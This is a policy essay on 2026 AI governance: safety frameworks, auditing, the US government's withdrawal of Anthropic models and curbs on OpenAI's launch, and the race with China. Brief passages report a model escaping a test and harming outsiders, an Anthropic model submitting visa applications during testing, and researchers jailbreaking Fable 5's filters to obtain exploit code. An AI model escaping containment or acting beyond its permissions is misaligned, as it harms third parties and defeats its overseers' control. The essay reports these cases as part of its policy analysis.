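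The reasons legislators give would be better evidence. If they usually drop a strict clause because companies already take the precaution voluntarily, frameworks are working as substitutes. Frameworks are working as templates if legislators add a duty because several companies have shown it to be practical. Comparing states with similar bills and similar public alarm would also help, provided companies' existing practices influenced the debates differently. Nobody seems to have made that comparison, and with so few laws it would be weak evidence. Illinois may eventually provide a test, because its audits should turn into approvals if the stepping-stone argument is right.

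On present evidence, frameworks have probably made the second and third arrangements more likely, and may have done the same for the fourth. There is little sign that they have made statutory licensing more likely. Critics can also fight each step separately, and they have often won. The risk of losing a later vote therefore seems a weak reason to give up whatever benefits the first step brings.

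### Auditing companies against their own rules

Dean Ball offers critics an alternative to requiring approval for each model. Ball was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and describes himself in an 80,000 Hours interview as "a regulation sceptic and techno-optimist". He worries that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early rules could turn out badly and be hard to undo. But he mocks the idea that it's enough to hold a terrorist liable for a pandemic, and thinks AI companies have some responsibility for reducing well-known dangers.

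He proposes that independent auditors check whether companies follow their own frameworks. This fits with *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which argues that the law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. An auditor can examine a company throughout the year while it keeps releasing models. Officials also don't need to decide what makes a model safe, which they may not know. In June, Ball complained in *What Should Be Done*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that federal testing had become a licensing system in practice and that nobody knew what a company had to do to pass.

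Auditing needn't replace liability either. Ball earlier proposed shielding some developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse, but *Liability for misuse of models*, a forum discussion of the proposal, notes that the shield did not cover loss of control. A company whose model escaped from a test and harmed outsiders could still have been sued, as OpenAI might be over the attack on Hugging Face.

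The proposal's weakness is that a company can pass by promising very little. If a company sets a biological threshold so high that no model will reach it for years, an honest auditor will report full compliance. The FRONTIER Act tries to fix this for the largest companies by having verifiers judge whether the framework itself is adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so verifiers would have to count the benefits that accelerationists accuse regulators of ignoring.

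The stepping-stone argument is strongest here. Under the bill, a company can still release a model after a bad verdict, but it has 14 days to say what it will do about the problem, and the verifier refers the case to the Secretary of Commerce if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. With a short amendment, Congress could later make release depend on a good verdict, which would create licensing through private verifiers. Ball's narrower audit would be harder to convert into licensing because the auditor checks only whether a company kept its word, not whether a model is safe enough.

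Either kind of audit also depends on auditors who are competent and hard to fool. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack features that are standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. Charlie Bullock, whom Hashim quotes on Anthropic's draft, expects self-certified auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available". The government could prevent some of that by licensing the auditors without licensing the models. American states already license accountants without approving the products of the companies those accountants audit.

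## US government control of model releases in 2026

No American law requires a company to get permission before it releases an AI model. But in June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had just released and persuaded OpenAI to hold back another. Critics had long warned that governments would end up deciding which models people could use. To some extent that has happened, but the companies' safety frameworks had little to do with it.

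### The order of 2 June

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos and restricted it to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The White House then drafted an executive order letting officials examine such models before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's briefing *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that the final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

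Trump signed that version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following arrangement:

- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process for testing their hacking ability.
- A developer can ask whether its model is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
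- The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help defend critical infrastructure.

All of this is voluntary. Section 3(c) bars reading these provisions as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot use this part of the order as a legal basis for licensing, but section 5 leaves their powers under other laws intact. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

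### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong filters. The same day, it released Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer filters, to a small group of organisations for defensive work.

On the evening of Friday 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government did not order a general shutdown.

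The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's filters and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

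Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, Amazon's technique added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the government has not published evidence against it, and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test.

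Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work. The government restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Fortune (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The term is vague, but the changes Anthropic has described all concern security. For example, the company promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for testing them.

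### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI planned to start with 20 partners, and Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

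OpenAI's own framework didn't require the limited preview. The company had placed the model below its Critical threshold for hacking and intended to offer it to everyone on the first day. OpenAI agreed to the request as a short-term step but argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began.

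The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary testing framework. They finished on time but didn't publish it. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official argues that the government doesn't have to "broadcast" something to everyone just because it isn't classified.

Some of the contents have leaked. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but that a source familiar with the briefing said officials hadn't clearly defined either condition. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch and limit their own employees' access to it during the review. Limiting employee access could be useful, since the Hugging Face incident mostly involved an unreleased prototype.

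Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, and people disagree about whether this helps their developers. These developers face fewer obstacles, but customers may come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. The exclusion also applies to the Chinese open models that worry US officials.

On 1 September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four government bodies to make them disclose the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Six weeks later, the public still didn't know which models the framework covered or who had a copy, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

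### The White House Accord

The administration's next step was public and much gentler. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

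1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keeps them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The Accord originally had no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed to have an internal team, an auditor and a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. They also agreed to have minimum standards by 31 January and aim to hold the first board review by the same date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the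 auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

None of the four layers gives the government a say over releases. The Accord is close to what Thierer calls soft law, and a critic who objects to the secret testing framework could accept it without contradiction. The Accord would be a stronger example of self-restraint if the same government hadn't recently shown what it could do to a company. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the government's AI task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

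### Why Ball and Conner call it licensing

Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, and Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, both think the government has created a licensing system in practice. Ball made this argument when Trump signed the June order. By 26 June he thought he had been proved right, and complained in Hyperdimensional that even the administration didn't seem to know which precautions would satisfy it.

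In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. The government sets the standard, influences who gets a model early and decides when the public can have it. What happened to Anthropic is a warning to other companies not to refuse.

A threat like that can work even if the government rarely carries it out. Suppose a company expects a 12-day delay to cost it $100 million. It also estimates that if it refuses the delay, there is a 20% chance the government will force it to withdraw the model, which would cost $1 billion. The expected cost of refusing is $200 million, so the company accepts the delay even though no law requires it to.

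The evidence for a settled system is still thin, consisting mainly of one order, one request two weeks later, and a document that outsiders haven't seen. No company is publicly known to have refused a request, so the consequences of refusing are unknown. But if this is licensing, it lacks most of the protections a statute would give applicants. The approval of new medicines, which libertarians generally dislike, is a useful comparison.

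| | New medicine | Frontier AI model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Congress has listed the grounds for refusal | The threshold is classified and the framework unpublished |
| Deadline | 180 days by statute, though reviews often take longer | Up to 30 days for government testing, but no stated limit on how long only trusted partners may have the model |
| Reasons | The regulator has to give them | The letter to Anthropic gave no specific details |
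| Appeal | A hearing, then a federal court | The June order creates no enforceable rights, and the main export-control statute excludes ordinary judicial review |
| Selling without approval | Illegal | Breaks no published rule, but the government may use other powers |

These gaps make favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines the White House secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model and denying it to the Democrats. He has no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders might never find out if it did.

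Conner and Anthropic both think the government should have some power over releases. Conner would give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic said, even in its protest of 12 June, that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent statutory process.

An accelerationist can reply that a licensing statute might be worse. The June restrictions each lasted less than three weeks, while medicines often wait most of a year for approval, and an agency with its own staff and budget is hard to abolish. This is a fair argument against copying drug regulation, but a weaker one against a law like Conner's proposal, which would let companies release models by default and require the government to justify each restriction.

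### What caused the intervention

The critics predicted that governments would take control of model releases, and many expected the companies' own caution to be the reason. The US government did take control, under a president who boasted in a June order of refusing to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". It is much less clear whether the companies caused this.

Safety frameworks are the least convincing explanation for the government's control of model releases. Anthropic's has no threshold for hacking, the ability that alarmed officials, and OpenAI's would have allowed the general release of GPT-5.6. The June order relies on the NSA's classified tests instead of any company's thresholds. The companies' other voluntary practices may have mattered more. Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and the order's "trusted partners"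 closely resemble the organisations that got Mythos in April. A critic could reasonably say that Anthropic's caution had shown officials how to release a model in stages.

Some critics blame the companies' own warnings for the government's intervention. On 10 June, two days before the export controls, Amodei had called for compulsory testing and cited Mythos as emblematic of AI's dangers. Yann LeCun, Meta's former AI research chief, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" and wrote that "one reaps what one sows". Thierer thought Anthropic had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington", but he condemned the government's action as a serious escalation in the politicisation of AI. Just Security quotes both. The warnings may have made officials quicker to believe the worst. But Amodei had been giving them for years, and until spring 2026 the administration had mostly treated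 them as a sales pitch. The complaint that led to the export controls came from Amazon and concerned one jailbreak.

Mythos's measured hacking ability explains the timing better. The White House started work on the order after Anthropic announced Mythos. GPT-5.6, which the government restricted next, performed about as well as Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark. But ability alone can't explain the withdrawal of Fable 5 if Anthropic is right that far weaker models could do what Amazon had demonstrated.

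The government's quarrel with Anthropic might explain its actions. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and the two were fighting in court. The government then sent Anthropic a legal order on a Friday evening, while it sent OpenAI a request. But Anthropic's model was already on the market and OpenAI's wasn't, so timing alone may explain the difference. The government also dropped the controls fairly quickly, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the NSA to use Mythos. Even Conner, who stresses the administration's hostility to Anthropic, accepts that the government's action may have been legitimate.

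The Commerce Department probably used an export law because it had no law written for dangerous AI models. As a result, a worry about a jailbreak led to a ban on foreigners, although Americans can use a jailbreak just as well. A law written for AI models might have produced a more sensible order, but it might not have stopped officials from using export controls. Conner therefore wants disclosure and court review to apply whichever power the government uses.

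This evidence suggests that the model's ability gave the government a reason to act, and that officials improvised because no statute told them how. The quarrel may have made the result harsher. Frameworks were probably not an important cause, since it is hard to believe that officials would have ignored Mythos without them.

The outcome is awkward for accelerationists who fought every proposed statute. Sacks reportedly helped stop the May draft, and within a month the administration had imposed a restriction without a published process. This doesn't prove that they should have supported a statute, because someone can consistently oppose both, as Thierer does. In August he told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than anything under Biden. His objection isn't partisan, and he is right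 about the arbitrariness.

### Licensing the publication of weights

A licensing system that covered open-weight models would also face an obstacle in the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means requiring permission to publish. But Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech at all.

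The closest precedents concern computer code. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the 1990s export controls on encryption because he needed a licence to publish a program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed that the program's source code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules and the larger panel never decided it. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against publishing it because of what the program did.

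Weights fit the second case better than the first. Programmers read source code to learn how something works, and the panel in Bernstein's case relied on that. People can't read weights that way, and a government would want to restrict them because of what the model can do. But researchers do study weights, and a developer who publishes them shares information that others can examine and build on.

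Vagle recommends designing any licensing system with First Amendment protections, even though the question is open. The Supreme Court described such protections in 1965, when it struck down Maryland's system for approving films. It said a censor must promptly go to court or let the film be shown, the censor must prove that the film is unprotected, and the court must decide quickly. In later cases, the justices also objected to licensing rules that gave officials unlimited discretion.

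*The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. If judges treated weights as speech, the administration could hardly extend its present system to them, because a developer can't challenge a classified threshold it hasn't seen, and the June order doesn't require officials to go to court before they delay a release.

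## The argument from competition with China

On 13 June, the day after the US government's order took Fable 5 offline, the Chinese developer Zhipu launched its GLM-5.2 model. Zhipu cited the withdrawal as evidence that customers can't rely on American models, and its shares rose 33%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. Many critics fear that American companies' own caution will help China in the same way, but on a larger scale.

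Competition with China is a good argument against a long halt by American companies alone. It is a much weaker argument against the safety frameworks, which have so far delayed those companies by weeks, compared with a lead of several months.

### The argument and its supporters

The argument has four premises:

1. Safety frameworks slow American developers down.
2. Chinese developers accept no comparable limits.
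3. The lost time could let China take the lead.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers the frameworks guard against.

Sacks wrote in July that other countries "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). A month later, Kahn quoted him as saying that an AI regulator would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints". One speaker in a U.S. Congress hearing transcript (2025) says that the future balance of power "may very well be determined by who leads in AI". Leavy calls slowing down "an act of painful self-sabotage" in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026).

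Sacks was attacking regulation and Leavy was attacking Amodei's plan for pacing, but a company loses the same time whether it chooses a delay or a law imposes one. Unlike a law, however, a framework is something a company can abandon quickly, and several frameworks already include provisions for careless rivals.

Anthropic agrees that the United States should stay ahead. Its May 2026 policy paper, *2028*, describes a Chinese lead as one of the greatest threats to a good outcome from AI. The company and its critics therefore disagree mainly about how much time the United States can spare and how best to keep the lead.

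### How far ahead American developers are

Anthropic estimated in its paper that American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but said such estimates are uncertain. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open models, which are mostly Chinese, were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking.

OpenAI's two pauses of known length add up to 25 days, or about a fifth of a four-month lead. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would use up half to three-quarters of that lead. The objection is therefore much stronger against his proposed law than against any current framework.

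How much a delay shortens the American lead depends partly on how Chinese developers advance. A two-month delay takes two months off the lead if they advance independently, but less if they mainly copy released American models, because delaying a release delays them too. Delaying a company's use of each new model in its own research shortens the lead more, because the company may lose that time again with every generation.

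The American advantage in computing power is much larger. Anthropic's paper cites a study estimating that, if the US tightened its export controls, it would have roughly 11 times the computing power of China's AI industry. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and projects that this will rise to 141,000 by early 2028.

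China's main problem is a shortage of chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. According to figures from Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei, a component that AI chips need, and gets nearly three times as much computing power out of each gigabyte. Multiplying these ratios puts Huawei's output at about 0.5% of Nvidia's, and the same calculation for 2028 gives about 1%. The two sources disagree about whether Huawei is falling further behind, but both put its output at 4% of Nvidia's or less.

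Production figures understate what Chinese developers can use, because they leave out American chips that companies smuggle into China or rent abroad. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in South-East Asia. When Anthropic wrote, US export law covered chip sales but not remote access, and a bill to cover remote access had passed the House but not the Senate.

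### Kimi K3

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, did more than any other model to revive the China argument. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 24 times as many as OpenAI's larger open model, and Moonshot ranked it above every rival except Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, according to Quartz (2026). Axios reported that it beat both in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). On Arena, a site that ranks models by people's votes, it placed above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 for text and cost roughly 40% less.

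On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying. "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable," he wrote, in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. He said Moonshot had built a platform that switched between methods of accessing American models to avoid detection. The State Department had already named the company in an April cable about theft by Chinese AI developers.

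Fable 5 had been on general sale for only about 18 days when K3 came out, three in June and fifteen in July, so distillation from it can hardly account for the whole of K3. Kratsios could still be right, because a developer can train on copied answers late in the process.

The distillation accusation also makes K3 weaker evidence that China is about to take the lead. Amodei argued in Anthropic's July statement that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but can't help them match or pass it. The frameworks' delays can't explain K3's success either, because OpenAI's pauses came after K3 was released.

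In response, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested sanctions, and a small group of advisers in Washington reportedly discussed banning Chinese open models. According to Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, a ban would aim to prevent a crippling cyberattack and protect the American lead. An executive at the software company Replit told her that a ban would "create an awful precedent" and that cheap Chinese models were useful because they pushed prices down.

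The White House settled on a distinction between copying models and releasing them openly. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios defended "legitimate" distillation, which companies use to make smaller models, while condemning what Moonshot had allegedly done. This distinction would let the government punish one company without restricting open models in general. Punishing Moonshot wouldn't undo the release of K3, which people could already download by 28 July.

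American companies can make large-scale distillation harder by looking for fake accounts and suspicious patterns of use. This overlaps with the misuse monitoring described in their frameworks, so a company that dropped its safeguards to move faster might become easier to copy.

### China's rules and frameworks

Sacks is mostly right that Chinese developers don't accept the same constraints on catastrophic risk, but they do face regulation. Kahn points out that Chinese rules on data labelling and AI-generated content are stricter than American ones.

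| Rule or framework | What it asks for | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI (2023) | A security assessment and registration for many public chatbots | Yes, but not for models a company uses only internally |
| Labelling rules (September 2025) | Labels on AI-generated text, images, sound and video | Yes |
| Standard for generative AI services (2024, national standard from 2025) | Tests of training data and answers for banned content | Formally voluntary, but regulators rely on it in assessments |
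| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | Precautions against many risks, including weapons and loss of control | No |
| Industry alliance's safety commitments (December 2024) | Safety testing and more openness, promised by 17 companies | No |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (July 2025) | Thresholds for hacking, biology, deception and other dangers | No |

China's binding rules are mainly about content. Under its standard for generative AI services, a developer prepares at least 500 questions that its chatbot should refuse, many of them political, and the chatbot should refuse at least 95% of them. A chatbot could pass this test and still help a determined attacker. Anthropic cites a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with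 8% for the American models tested.

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is the closest Chinese equivalent to the American companies' safety frameworks. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute, wrote it with Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing. The framework sets red lines that a model must not cross and yellow lines as early warnings. When the laboratory tested leading models in 2025, none crossed a red line, but it couldn't rule out that most had passed the yellow line for biology and chemistry. Anthropic had been similarly unsure about Claude Opus 4 that May.

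Nothing obliges Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba to follow another laboratory's safety framework. By Anthropic's count, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025, and none had published results of tests related to weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic competes with these companies, but the Future of Life Institute found a similar gap and does not compete with them.

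China's experience is evidence against the idea that any official testing must cripple an industry. Its developers came close to the American frontier even though many of their products need a government assessment that no American law requires. But screening a chatbot's answers is probably much cheaper than securing a frontier model, so the comparison doesn't show that every safety rule is affordable.

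### What a Chinese lead would mean

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". Amodei expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to take risks with AI that might escape control. Even if they avoided a disaster, he thinks they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

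Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop, but thinks Amodei mostly asserts the rest of the argument rather than demonstrating it. A country might have the best model and still lack the factories, minerals and engineers to build drones. It might also lead for a month and then fall behind again. Bauschard wants people who warn of a Chinese lead to say which ability they mean, how big the advantage would be, and whether the other side could counter it.

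Anthropic's paper gives one specific example: if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese state would have had first access to a tool for finding and combining software flaws. Even a lead of a few months would be dangerous, because that is enough time to break into many systems.

Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that advanced AI may escape human control and then assuming that Chinese AI would obey its government. The passage Bauschard quotes doesn't support this, because Amodei considers both possibilities in it. Still, people who expect humans to lose control of AI no matter who builds it have little reason to care which country builds it first.

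The danger of a Chinese lead, however great, has to be weighed against the danger that restraint reduces. Suppose a safety measure raises the chance of a Chinese lead from 10% to 12% and lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 4%. The measure is worthwhile unless a Chinese lead would be more than half as bad as the catastrophe. A critic who thinks the chance of catastrophe was close to zero all along will reject the measure for that reason rather than because of China.

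### A race between two developers

In a simple hypothetical race, an American and a Chinese developer start from the same point, and each can be careful or fast. The careful approach takes six months longer and has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, while the fast one has a 40% chance. Whoever finishes first decides the outcome. Each developer values its own safe victory at 10, its rival's at 4 and a catastrophe at 0. If both work at the same speed, each has an even chance of finishing first.

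| | Chinese developer is careful | Chinese developer is fast |
|---|---|---|
| American developer is careful | 6.3 each | American 2.4, Chinese 6.0 |
| American developer is fast | American 6.0, Chinese 2.4 | 4.2 each |

The critics are right that if the Chinese developer is fast, the American one should be fast too, because 4.2 is better than 2.4. But if the Chinese developer is careful, the American one does better by being careful too, with 6.3 instead of 6.0. Both would therefore gain from an agreement to be careful, and neither would want to break it as long as it could verify that the other was complying.

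The score for being careful depends on the size of an American developer's lead. A developer eight months ahead can be careful and still finish first, which scores 9.0, compared with 6.0 for being fast. A developer only three months ahead loses if it is careful and its rival is fast, which scores 2.4.

The three-month case is also the hardest for diplomacy. If both developers are careful, the Chinese one finishes second and gets 3.6, compared with 2.4 if the American developer races. China might therefore accept a deal that requires both to be careful. But the Chinese developer could get 6.0 by secretly speeding up, so America would need reliable ways to check that it was complying.

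This assumes that each side prefers a rival's victory to a catastrophe. If a rival's victory is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe, instead of 4, then being fast is better whatever the rival does when the two sides start level. It scores 6.0 instead of 4.5 against a careful rival, and 3.0 instead of 0 against a fast one. Treating a Chinese victory as equal to extinction therefore makes extinction more likely by encouraging speed.

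Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied races to develop AI in "Racing to the Precipice" (2013). In their model, teams give up safety to gain speed, and the winner's level of safety is the chance of avoiding disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's safe victory, from 0 (no worse than its own) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). A lead of 1 is just enough to offset the speed a team loses by choosing complete safety.

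When both teams know the size of the lead, the leader can maintain a safety level of at most the lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. If the leader chose a higher level, the team behind would do better by cutting its own safety and overtaking. A lead of 0.3 with enmity of 1 gives only a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. Either doubling the lead or halving the enmity raises this to 60%.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's abilities, which is a drawback of publishing estimates of the gap. But they didn't model an agreement under which each side can check the other's precautions.

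Some Chinese researchers reason about the race the same way as their American counterparts. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a DeepSeek employee, Liu Shengyu, who expects AI to overtake him at his job within a year. He keeps working because other companies' models "would develop all the same", and he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

### Protecting the lead without racing

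Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead either by accelerating or by holding its rival back. With a two-year lead, he said, American companies might spend six months making their systems safe, but an even race would leave "no options". He prefers to hold China back by restricting its access to chips. In Senate testimony, Anthropic executive Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within America's control that could close the gap.

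In December 2025, President Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so three million of them would equal roughly 37 data centres the size of Horinger. Anyone worried mainly about a Chinese lead should be far more concerned about sales on that scale than about a 25-day pause.

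Supporters of chip sales reply that Chinese developers will otherwise learn to build on Huawei's chips, and that America gains influence if the world depends on its technology. Sacks includes a "pro-export" policy in his plan for winning. Huawei is not close to meeting Chinese demand, however, which weakens the reply.

Chip controls may also make China more hostile. A forum post, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look aggressive to another and lead to an arms race. Bauschard cites a warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or attack American AI projects if it thought the United States was about to gain a lasting advantage. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, controls that increased the lead by 20% but enmity by 30% would reduce the leader's safety by about 8%.

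Protecting models from theft has fewer drawbacks. A six-week delay sets a company back six weeks, but the theft of its best model's weights could wipe out its whole lead overnight. The frameworks already include protections against theft, so critics who fear China should want those protections to be stricter. They should have objected in 2025, when Anthropic stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders. Leavy wants America to publish the leading open model, which is also hard to reconcile with keeping its best technology from China.

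### What Amodei proposes, and Beijing's reply

Amodei considers China the toughest dilemma in pacing AI. Bauschard reports that Amodei's September essay allows democracies to slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects. In calling the plan a gift to China, Leavy overlooks this limit. But applying the limit would be risky when nobody knows the exact size of the lead. If American companies slowed down by six months because they believed they were seven months ahead, but their lead was only four months, they would end up two months behind.

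In the same essay, Amodei asked the US government not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead.

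Xiang has identified a real difficulty. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual one. On that view, chip controls are something to bargain with. Amodei's November essay treats them as fixed, calling for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

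Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that in December Amodei said he would support a pause in frontier development only if it was verifiable and included China. Some promises are easier to verify than others. Epoch could estimate Horinger's size partly from satellite images, but such images can't show what the chips are computing. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem in 1963, when they banned atmospheric nuclear tests, which they could detect from a distance, but not underground tests.

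Smaller agreements need less trust. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. During a state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* had urged the two governments to start by defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research. Amodei thinks they might also cooperate to keep AI from helping people make biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten China too.
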